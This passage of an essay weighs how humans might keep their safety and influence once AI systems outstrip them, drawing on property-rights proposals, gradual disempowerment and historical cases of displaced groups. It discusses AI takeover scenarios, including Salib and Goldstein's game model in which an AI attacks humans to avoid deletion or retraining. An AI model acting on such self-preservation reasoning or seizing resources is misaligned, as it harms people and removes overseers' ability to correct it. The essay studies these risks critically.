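Assadi considers three rules that AI systems might adopt in place of property for everyone. Under the first, a single AI owns everything. He accepts that property law could not restrain this AI, because it would have nobody left to alarm. In January 2026, he put the chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to produce such a system at only 5 to 10 percent. AI did less of the leading laboratories' research then than it does now.

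Under the second rule, only those with superhuman skill at coordinating can own property. AI systems might coordinate this well by using "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Assadi doubts that these would work perfectly, since one side could hide a back door in the bot and a weaker side might be unable to inspect it. He adds that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he may never understand how Amazon works. But the police would stop Amazon if it tried, and humans might have no police that AI systems had to obey.

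Under the third rule, only AIs would have property rights. Filan argues that weaker AI systems might see no threat to themselves if stronger ones robbed humans, because the line could obviously be drawn between humans, who would do no useful work, and the weaker AIs, which would do at least some.

Assadi replies that the weaker systems will become obsolete too. He imagines three grades of AI, the lowest of which does the simpler jobs and saves its wages. When better systems take over those jobs, the lowest grade will be in the humans' position, with savings but no work, so it has a reason to oppose any rule that lets others rob anyone who is no longer useful. The strongest systems may never become obsolete, but they may still want the others' labour. If the strongest make up 60 percent of the workforce and robbing humans leads the other 40 percent to strike or demand more pay, the robbery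 may not be worth it. Filan answers that the strongest AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker ones could threaten to wreck the machines first.

This reply works well against a rule that protects only workers, but poorly against one that protects only AIs. Weak systems that fear obsolescence would be just as safe under a rule that covers retired AIs and leaves humans out, so they could ask for that instead. Assadi replies that the world has many natural dividing lines and most of them never lead to war. He expects humans and AIs to work together for a long time in the same companies and countries, so "AIs against humans" would be only one split among many. He thinks it would become an obvious one if humans kept AIs as slaves, and points to the massacre of the French in Haiti after its slaves had won their freedom. He puts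 the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if humans follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

Filan also notes that people don't behave as the argument predicts. They kill pigs without worrying that AI systems will one day follow their example. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about it, whereas AI systems will know that stronger successors are coming.

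### People whom property law left out

Colonial Virginia drew and maintained a line of this kind. Anthony Johnson, an African who arrived there in 1621, gained his freedom and by the 1650s held 250 acres. After he died in 1670, a jury found that the colony could take land he had owned because he was Black "and by consequence an alien". An act of 1662 had already made the children of enslaved women slaves for life, so each person's side of the line was known from birth. In 1705 the colony ordered parish officers to seize the horses, cattle and hogs that slaves owned and spend the proceeds on the poor.

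White Virginians went on buying, mortgaging and inheriting land for the next 160 years without fearing that the same would happen to them. After Nat Turner's revolt killed about 55 white people in 1831, the legislature debated whether to end slavery because it was so dangerous, but kept it and passed harsher laws against Black people.

Johnson's case counts against Assadi's expectation that humans will be safer than the Aboriginal Tasmanians were because humans and AIs will start out under the same property law. Johnson had used Virginia's courts and owned land under its rules, but white Virginians still found a way to exclude people like him. Respect for property even helped sustain slavery. By 1860 enslaved people were worth about $3 billion to their American owners, more than the country's railways and factories together. When Britain freed the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s, it paid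 £20 million to their former owners and nothing to the freed people.

For centuries, English law also denied married women many of the property rights it gave others. Under the doctrine of coverture, a wife's money, wages and furniture became her husband's, and he controlled her land. This lasted from the Middle Ages until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882, even while England had some of the most secure property rights in the world. Rich fathers protected their daughters by putting property into trusts. But husbands had little reason to fear the precedent, because the rule applied only to wives.

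Old age and disability are different, because almost anyone may come to them. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 disabled patients. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home crippled. Hitler halted the gassings three weeks later, though other reasons may have contributed, and doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Still, Galen made the same argument as Assadi, and it seems to have had some effect. No comparable public protest stopped the murder of the Jews. Most Germans could imagine becoming disabled, but not becoming Jewish. AI systems can likewise expect to become obsolete but not to become human, so this kind of self-interest may not lead them to protect humans.

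### What happened to Europe's landlords

European landowners are a more hopeful precedent, because many of them lived on rents and lost most of their power during industrialisation. In the 1870s roughly 7,000 families owned about four fifths of Britain's land. Cheap imported grain then halved the price of wheat within about twenty years. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949, and the House of Lords lost its power to block such laws.

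Some of England's old elite families have stayed rich. By one estimate, the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England's land. Probate records suggest that people who died with a hereditary title in the decade to 2018 left roughly £16 million on average. Families with rare surnames who were rich in the mid-nineteenth century were still richer than average in the early twenty-first.

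Landlords in Estonia and East Germany did much worse than those in Ireland. The British government lent Irish tenants the money to buy their farms and from 1903 paid landlords a 12 percent bonus for selling. Newly independent Estonia took nearly all the great estates in 1919, most of them from Baltic German families, and paid very little for them. In East Germany in 1945, the Soviet occupiers and their local allies took every estate of more than 100 hectares and paid nothing. The Irish landlords had supporters in the Parliament that set the terms, while the Estonian and East German landlords lost their estates after wars had destroyed the states that protected them.

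Britain is therefore a favourable case, and counting only titled people makes it look even better. Britain never had more than a few hundred peers at a time in the eighteenth century, while nobles made up about 7 or 8 percent of Spain's population in 1768. Very few of those Spanish nobles' descendants can be living on rents today. Humans who expect to do as well as the heirs of English dukes are basing that expectation on the few noble families that kept their wealth.

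### Losing a share without theft

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the same history to argue that owners can lose most of their share of an economy even if nobody takes their property. European aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, but within two centuries they had lost most of their economic and political importance. He thinks this happened mainly because the important kind of capital changed. Farmland fell from more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 to about 2 percent in 2010, so a family that kept every acre would still have lost nearly all of its share.

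The landowners could have bought shares in canals, railways and cotton mills, and some did. But Millidge argues that it is hard to buy a share of everything that grows, because much of the growth comes from new firms. Outsiders often can't invest in these firms early, and the founders know far more about the firms' prospects than outsiders do. Managers also have more practical control than shareholders. He expects these problems to be worse for humans who invest in companies that AI systems founded, run and understand.

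Even if AI systems get only a small share of the new wealth from human-owned capital, their gains add up. Suppose humans start out owning everything, nobody spends anything, and human-owned capital produces new wealth equal to its own value each time the economy doubles. Humans keep most of this new wealth and AI systems get the rest, which then grows at the same rate for them. After ten doublings, the results are as follows.

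| Part of the new wealth that humans keep | Human share of the economy | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge thinks incumbents in the industrial revolution probably captured less than half of the new wealth. A similar share would put humans in the bottom row of the table or below it. Humans would still be far richer than today, and he expects most people to live very well during such a transition. But with 6 percent of the wealth, they could be outbid for anything in limited supply, such as land and energy, and would have little control over what happened next.

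Some readers of the argument replied that if everyone's AI systems worked entirely for their owners, founders and managers could no longer keep part of the profit for themselves. It would be as if the aristocrats had employed industrialists who wanted only to enrich them. This seems right, but it makes human wealth depend on solving alignment, and the case for relying on property law was that it might work even if alignment wasn't solved.

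Another reader did not mind if humans peacefully lost their share, because he thought advanced AIs might deserve to inherit the future much as children do. In reply, someone asked if they could have all his possessions.

### Trading with an AI that might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue, but for a different reason. They start from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If the AI has goals of its own, the developer will want to delete or retrain it, and the AI will want to disable humans first. In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

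| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side doesn't, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

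Salib and Goldstein argue that a rule against deleting AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans keep an AI working for them and get 3,500, while the rule obliges them to leave it 1,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans would do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it, which would get them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not leave the AI more than 1,000 and still have 3,000 for themselves. Humans also lose whatever AI gains under the rule, so they would always be tempted to repeal it.

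A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack. The other two rights support the contracts. An AI gains nothing from a payment that anyone can confiscate, and without a right to sue for damage it might agree to a deal only because the other side had threatened to destroy it.

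Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one side expects an attack, its best move is still to attack, so each has to believe that the other prefers to trade. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself help show that preference.

They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. An AI that values next year's income at half of this year's would value an endless series of trades at twice what they bring in each year. It would therefore prefer trade to a surprise attack worth 5,000 only if trade brought in more than 2,500 a year, however long the trade lasted.

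Their argument also depends on humans having something to sell. They think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time, but they accept that AI rights would stop protecting people if human work lost its value. An AI short of energy, for example, might take over the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Assadi's argument doesn't have this weakness, because he thinks humans could be safe living only on income from what they own.

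Assadi also expects rights to change how companies build AI, while Salib and Goldstein take the AI's goals as given. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover its costs only by training an AI that wanted to pay it back. Filan has asked whether this is secretly a proposal to pause AI development, since few companies would pay to train a worker that might leave. Assadi accepts that it would act as a pause if alignment proved hard. Filan also objects that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could probably train it to do anything else, so humans would not need property law to protect them. Assadi replies that later generations of AI may drift away from the values of the first ones, and he wants property rights in place by then.

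### Objections to AI legal personhood

AI systems with these rights could gain power faster. Suppose AI systems earn wages equal to half of national income and save half of what they earn. If the country's total wealth is five times its yearly income, they could buy 5 percent of that wealth in the first year. Without the right to wages, that money would have gone to the humans who own the AI systems. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property whatever humans do, but the speed matters if humans need time to learn how to control them.

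To address this objection, Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy or improve themselves freely, or give them broad privacy rights, and courts would stop protecting the property of an AI that used it to become more dangerous. They also argue that rights can't make a conflict more likely, because without rights an AI that stood some chance of winning would almost certainly attack. This argument relies heavily on the payoffs in their table. If humans can align or control such an AI without granting it rights, then by granting them humans would give up power and get nothing in return.

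The mistake would be hard to undo. If humans cancelled the rights later, they would seize the property of every AI that had trusted them, and by Assadi's own reasoning other AI systems would learn that no owner's property was safe.

Pope Leo XIV objects to AI rights for a different reason. In an address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, he warned against giving AI agents rights or legal personhood and said that the humans who develop them should clearly bear the responsibility for what they do (AFP, 2026). Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* also covers the address.

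Today, someone harmed by an AI can try to sue the company behind it. If the AI were a separate legal person, the company could say the AI had acted for itself, and the AI might have spent its money or moved it abroad. Shareholders already have similar protection, since the law usually doesn't make them pay their company's debts. Salib and Goldstein would answer that a court can't fine an AI that owns nothing, so an AI would need rights for the law to punish it directly.

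Lawmakers could let AI systems own property and still hold developers liable for the harm those systems cause. But a company that had to pay for its AI's mistakes would want tight control over what the AI did. The AI would then own property it wasn't free to use, and would have less reason to defend the laws that protected that property.

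## Keeping a say in government

Property law protects owners only until somebody changes it, so owners have good reason to want a say in making it. A group that has lost control can keep some influence if it holds seats in the new rulers' institutions, knows how to run the country, or provides taxes, work and soldiers that the rulers need.

### Seats in somebody else's parliament

New Zealand's Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867, late in the wars over land. Māori men could already vote if they held property individually, but most Māori land belonged to whole communities. Supporters of the seats wanted to reward the tribes that had fought for the government and to make further war less likely. Some settlers also feared that Māori would soon get individual titles and outvote them in northern districts. By population, Māori should have had about 15 seats, but Parliament kept the number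 at four until the 1990s.

The four Māori seats in New Zealand's 80-seat Parliament could decide who governed only when no party had a majority without them. For decades the Māori members could do little except object while Parliament made Māori land easier to buy. In 1946 the two main parties won 38 general seats each, and Labour stayed in office because it also held the four Māori seats. Matiu Rata, who held a Māori seat, was minister of Māori affairs when Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975. From 2008 the Māori Party supported a government led by the National Party, and in return it got a law that let Māori go to court again over rights to the coast. Parliament narrowed that right in 2025, when the government no longer needed the Māori Party's votes.

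There are now seven Māori seats. In *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament*, Rātana (2026) used preliminary results of the November 2026 election to count 36 members of Māori descent, about 27 percent of parliament. Most of them won general seats or entered through party lists, so proportional representation probably gives Māori more influence today than the reserved seats do.

A simple majority in Parliament can abolish the Māori seats. David Seymour, who leads the small party ACT, may ask for a binding referendum on abolishing them as part of a coalition deal, as Oliver (2026) reports in *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*. Abolition might not help his allies in the National Party. Farrar (2026), in *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, estimates that National would lose about nine general seats if voters on the Māori roll moved to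 the general roll. Having separate seats gives Māori less influence over the members everyone else elects.

The Sámi of northern Europe have their own elected parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. Norway's opened in 1989, some years after the government sent hundreds of police to clear protesters from the site of a dam on the Alta river. The parliaments run language and cultural programmes. Governments consult them on decisions that affect the Sámi, but the parliaments have no veto.

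Norway's Sámi Parliament has changed at least one large decision. It rejected the government's 2003 plan for land in Finnmark, the northernmost county, and the national parliament then negotiated with it directly. Under the resulting law, the state handed about 95 percent of the county to a new body, and the Sámi Parliament appoints half its board. Sweden's Sámi Parliament has had less success. A law requiring consultation took effect on 1 March 2022, and three weeks later the government approved an iron mine on reindeer-herding land at Gállok over the Sámi Parliament's objections. Norway had ratified an international convention on indigenous land rights and Sweden had not, which may explain part of the difference.

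Britain's hereditary peers started with a veto and lost it in stages. In 1909 the House of Lords, where nearly all members had inherited their seats, rejected a budget that taxed land. The government threatened to appoint hundreds of new peers to outvote the existing ones, and in 1911 the Lords agreed, by 131 votes to 114, to give up their veto over most laws. They could still delay a bill for about two years, and they used this power to hold up self-government for Ireland until September 1914. By then Britain was at war. It suspended the new law at once, and the law never took effect.

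In 1949, Parliament cut the time the Lords could delay a bill to about a year. In 1999 it removed 667 hereditary peers, according to Politics.co.uk's *House of Lords Act 1999*, but let 92 stay because the government wanted to pass the bill without a fight. The remaining hereditary peers held elections to fill vacancies, and in 2016 seven candidates competed for three electors' votes. The 92 rarely decided anything important, and the last of them lost their seats in April 2026. Macartney (2026), in *From aristocracy to ‘assetocracy’*, examines the wealth of the life peers who remain and questions how much removing the hereditary peers changed who holds power.

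In all these parliaments, the weaker party's members changed decisions when the majority was divided, in a hurry or worried about its reputation. At other times they mostly recorded their dissent. Zimbabwe's reserved seats had little value because one party had a majority without them. Similarly, seats for humans in a government run by AI systems would be most useful if the AI systems disagreed and needed human votes.

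### Officials the conquerors needed

After the Mongols conquered northern China, some of them reportedly wanted to clear out the farmers and turn the land into pasture. Yelü Chucai, who had served the defeated dynasty, told the Great Khan Ögedei around 1230 how much silver, silk and grain he could collect from the farmers in taxes. Ögedei let him try, and after seeing the first year's revenue, he left the farmers on their land. The story comes from admiring Chinese biographies, so it may exaggerate Yelü's role. About ten years later, Ögedei sold the right to collect the taxes to a Central Asian merchant who promised twice as much.

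People like Yelü Chucai had influence only while their rulers couldn't get the same knowledge elsewhere. The Arabs who conquered Persia in the 640s left tax collection to Persian secretaries, who kept the registers in Persian. Around 700 the governor of Iraq ordered an official to translate the registers into Arabic. According to the ninth-century historian al-Baladhuri, the Persian secretaries offered the official 100,000 silver coins to pretend it couldn't be done, but he refused.

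Persians who learned Arabic kept working as officials, and the Arabs adopted many Persian methods of taxation and court life. One family from the Persian-speaking east, the Barmakids, ran much of the government in the late eighth century, until the caliph Harun al-Rashid executed or imprisoned their leading men in 803. Most Persians adopted their conquerors' religion, Islam, over about three centuries, but they kept their language, and later dynasties made it a language of government again.

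The Mongols took Persia in the thirteenth century, and in 1295 their ruler Ghazan adopted Islam, the faith of most of his subjects. His Persian minister Rashid al-Din helped him limit arbitrary taxes. Persian ministers still risked being killed, however. Rashid al-Din was executed in 1318, and historians often note that only one chief minister of the Mongol rulers in Persia died a natural death.

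Of the conquered peoples discussed here, the Han Chinese had the most say in government under their conquerors, the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty and took Beijing in 1644. The Manchus were probably less than 1 percent of the population and had little experience of governing so many farmers and cities. They based their law code on the previous dynasty's, reopened the civil service examinations within two years, and gave each of the main ministries two heads, one Manchu and one Han Chinese. Han magistrates ran most of the counties. By the late eighteenth century many Manchus in Beijing spoke Chinese better than Manchu, although the emperors kept ordering them to study their own language.

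Han officials still could not choose the emperor, command the Manchu garrisons or decide much about Mongolia and Tibet. They could not even choose their own hairstyle, because from 1645 the Qing ordered Han men to shave the front of their heads and braid the rest. Qing troops massacred the people of several towns that refused. Han officials gained real military power only in the 1850s, when the garrisons failed to stop the Taiping rebellion and the court had to let the officials raise their own armies.

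The Mongols had also ruled China, but they relied less on Chinese officials because they could bring in Central Asians and other foreigners. They did not hold the full examinations again until 1315 and gave most of the top posts to people who weren't Chinese. How much power rulers shared with a subject people therefore depended only weakly on whether they adopted that people's methods, and more on whether they had anyone else to do the work.

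### Taxes, work and soldiers

Ordinary people have much less specialised knowledge than a minister, but a government may need large numbers of them for taxes, labour and military service. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then had to recall it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. Belgian workers won the vote for all adult men with a general strike in 1893, although richer men got extra votes. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

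Suppose a government collects 50 a year in taxes, and its citizens demand a reform that would cost it 10. If they could halve its tax revenue by refusing to pay, it would lose 25 and should give in. Now suppose it gets 92 a year from oil and only 8 from taxes. The same refusal would cost it 4, less than the reform would, so it can ignore them even though its doubled revenue makes the reform easier to afford.

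This can't fully explain who gets the vote. New Zealand let women vote in 1893 without expecting them to fight. Black Americans in the South paid taxes and served in two world wars, but most of them still could not vote until 1965. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* points out that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted, but that modern states did come to rely on their citizens in ways that made losing their cooperation damaging.

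Researchers usually look to oil states to see what happens when a government relies less on its citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

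The main objection is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. A repressive government might also come to depend on oil because it has driven out other industries. To address this, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over long periods, using data going back to 1800. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of its estimates suggested that they became less so.

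In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits in developing countries until governments seized the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Haber and Menaldo had also counted 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries as unharmed or better off, largely because most had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that this was the wrong comparison because countries without oil had made much more progress. Lall, who used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data, also found a link between oil and democracy only after the nationalisations.

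The timing fits the theory, since oil should weaken citizens only once the money goes to the government. But the Cold War ended during the same period, and Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil* (2018) considers whether that could explain the change. Many dictators without oil lost foreign aid around 1990 and had to make concessions at home. This explanation would still support the broader idea, because foreign aid, like oil money, frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers.

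The best evidence may come from countries whose oil began to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries where oil production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic too, but after 15 years these countries had gained about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among oil producers. Protests and electoral competition began to increase around the peak, and government revenue began to fall a year later. Other events might have coincided with the peaks, but that seems unlikely in so many countries.

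Researchers still disagree, and Brooks and Kurtz's *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* suggests that the field may be further from a consensus than it was a decade earlier. There is fairly good evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power, and a review by Ross (2015) also concludes this. The evidence that oil can ruin an established democracy is much weaker. Norway already had honest officials and free elections when it discovered oil, and it has kept both.

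### When governments and firms no longer need people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine expect AI to put governments everywhere in the position of oil states. They define the curse as the loss of any incentive to invest in people once AI can do their work. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and companies treat skilled staff well because competitors would otherwise hire them. If both earn their money from AI, these reasons disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would gain nothing by paying for them.

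Unlike oil, AI could also replace soldiers, police and officials. These people can refuse even a dictator's orders, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) stresses. In October 1989 security forces in Leipzig, East Germany, did not stop a march of about 70,000 people, and the government fell apart within weeks. Automated police would probably have obeyed an order to stop the march.

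Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control this way without any AI plotting against them. People influence governments and markets openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because both depend on their labour. Each step towards handing over control might be sensible for the firm or country that takes it, because firms that keep humans in charge would lose business to firms that don't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals.

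Elections and ownership could continue even as people lost influence over governments and companies. Politicians would still vote on laws, but AI systems would tell them which laws to pass, draft the text and carry them out. Shareholders would still own companies whose decisions they could no longer understand. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment if people remain well off, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer get what they need to live.

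Rulers of oil states have differed in how much of the money they share with their people. Drago and Laine quote other scholars' comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and had each been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Those scholars think rulers share the money when they fear losing power, and Oman's sultan had taken power during a rebellion. Omanis got hospitals but not much say in government. If AI removed the danger of rebellion, a ruler would have less reason to provide hospitals.

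One remedy is to tax AI and pay everyone an income. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive. But the tax would make the government the source of everyone's income while reducing its need for their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve an economic problem by making people more dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

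Norway offers some hope, but it is a limited test because its government still needs workers and taxpayers. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue there at only about 30 percent. Kuwait, where oil provides most of the revenue, had an elected parliament that could question and remove ministers. In May 2024 the country's ruler dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwait was never as democratic as Norway, but its citizens had few economic means to resist.

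### Would anyone stay in control?

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues disagree about what the paper gets wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that humans were ever in control. It argues that one person has almost no bargaining power against everyone else combined, yet most people are safe because others rarely unite against them, and that AI systems in China and America seem no more likely to collude. This is a good reply to fears of a coordinated takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence without one, much as horses lost their place on American farms without tractor owners colluding.

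*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence, but questions how the people at the top would lose theirs. If AI systems do what their owners want, all the income from AI goes to humans who own capital. Presidents and company heads could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a way to prevent it. On this view, unless the AI is misaligned, a few humans would likely end up with extreme power.

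This reply seems right about the people at the top, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else. A person with no wealth or political power would depend on a small group's goodwill and be in much the same position as if AI systems held the power. The reply is also weaker if AI systems can keep their wages, as Assadi proposes, although humans could tax those wages.

Others expect people to fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that a whole society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so strikes, new parties and hostile laws could come long before AI replaced most workers. But the strength of this opposition depends partly on its timing. A general strike would still be devastating today but would achieve little once AI did nearly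 all the work, and people may not be very worried until they start losing their jobs.

### AI and human culture

AI systems learned to write from human books, websites and conversations, so they may seem to have already adopted the culture of the people they might one day rule. In some ways they have gone further than the Manchus did, because they have used our languages from the start, can explain our law and religions, and have no older culture to protect.

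But the Han officials had influence because the Qing needed living people who knew how to govern. AI systems learn this from copies of what people wrote, and then don't need the writers. This is closer to what happened when the Persian registers were translated into Arabic. Humans may even be in the rulers' position for now, since governments increasingly ask AI systems to do work that officials used to do. They may also lack the trusted translator that a caliph had when he couldn't read his tax registers.

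Knowing a culture well is also different from caring about the people who made it. The Qianlong emperor put his name to more than 40,000 Chinese poems. He also hunted for insults to the Manchus in Chinese books, burned thousands of titles and executed some of the writers. His education probably made him better at finding the insults. A model trained on human writing also learns from the many arguments for conquest and slavery in it.

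Finally, AI may drift from the culture it started from. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the example shows how AI systems can pass on habits that no human chose. Kulveit and colleagues add that in the past, a culture that ruined the people who carried it usually died out with them. If AI systems carried such a culture, it could outlast the people it ruined.

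## Moral concern among the strong

A group with no seats, skills or taxes to bargain with can still hope that its rulers will think it wrong to hurt it. Hume expected this even for the powerless creatures he imagined. History has many examples of strong groups being kind, but most of these groups sacrificed little, so we can learn little from them about how strong groups behave when kindness conflicts with something they want. Cases in which a stronger party sacrificed a lot by restraining itself are more useful, but there are very few of them.

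### What Britain gave up

Around 1800, Britain was the world's leading slave trader. Its ships carried about half of the people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew more than half the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. In 1807 Parliament banned the trade, and in 1833 it passed a law to free the slaves in the Caribbean. Britain also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships, until Cuba, the last large buyer, banned imports in 1867.

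Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. For comparison, rich countries' foreign aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

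| Source of loss, 1808–1867 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trading and supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Payment to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

The items add up to 1.95 percent, slightly more than the total Kaufmann and Pape give. Most of the loss was business Britain would otherwise have done, which nobody can measure exactly. Government spending, including the payment to slave owners, came to only about 0.14 percent.

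The naval campaign achieved little for a long time. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the campaign occupied more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet at its peak, around 1850. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but slave traders shipped around 2.1 million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. The traders could usually escape a search by flying another country's flag. The biggest change came in 1850, when Brazil cracked down on slave imports after British warships entered its harbours and burned slave ships.

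### Whether abolition was really a sacrifice

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that ending slavery suited British capitalism. If he was right, abolition is poor evidence that moral concern can protect anyone.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was close to the height of its potential and that public pressure made the government act against the country's economic interests. Sugar production in the slave colonies reached a record in 1805. In the 35 years after Britain banned the slave trade, output in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's claim of decline discredited. The New York Review of Books agrees that Drescher undercut a vital part of Williams's theory, but adds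 that a later book by the historian David Eltis can be read as reviving some of Williams's other points.

People can also make a sacrifice by mistake. A letter in The New York Review of Books (1995) suggests that even if abolition was economically irrational, those who voted for it may have believed it would cost them nothing. The abolitionists did play down the cost of each step, and they wrongly predicted that other countries would soon follow Britain. But in 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to sell less to Africa without it. From 1835 to 1846, duties that kept out foreign slave-grown sugar cost British consumers at least an extra £5 million a year. Britons probably expected to pay less when the duties began, but they kept paying for years after they knew the cost.

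### Why Parliament kept paying

Most Britons thought slavery was immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but almost nobody campaigned against it before the 1780s. Many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown emphasises this gap between values and action in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*.

Kaufmann and Pape think the campaigners were willing to give up a few percent of national income because they were trying to save their own country. Most of the core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists), whom the law kept out of universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of one corrupt system. Many feared that God would punish England for it, and the loss of the American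 colonies in 1783 looked like the beginning of that punishment.

The abolitionists never had a majority, but both main parties had reasons to please them. Before 1807, only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to their cause. The Tories, who usually governed, were resisting demands for wider voting rights and religious equality, and banning the slave trade was a popular reform that left their power at home intact. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two groups trade votes on different issues. The abolitionists, known as the "Saints", would not compromise on slavery and disagreed among themselves about most other things, so politicians who joined them gained some of their popularity rather than votes on other issues.

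After the voting reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, while the two main parties were usually between 4 and 16 points apart. An 8-point lead would disappear if 4 percent of voters switched sides, equivalent to fewer than one Dissenter in five. In 1841 the government tried to cut the duties on foreign sugar, but thirty-three of its own members deserted it and it fell.

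Five years later, Parliament did equalise the duties, because consumers who wanted cheap sugar had organised too. Slave exports from West Africa then rose to more than 78,000 people a year. The abolitionists could impose a cost on the public when nobody organised against them, but they lost this vote to a large, organised opposition.

The people who stood to lose most were also few. By 1833 the planters and their allies had at most 19 reliable votes in the Commons. In the United States, slave owners were much richer and more powerful, and ending slavery took a civil war that killed some 700,000 people.

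### What the enslaved did, and what they got

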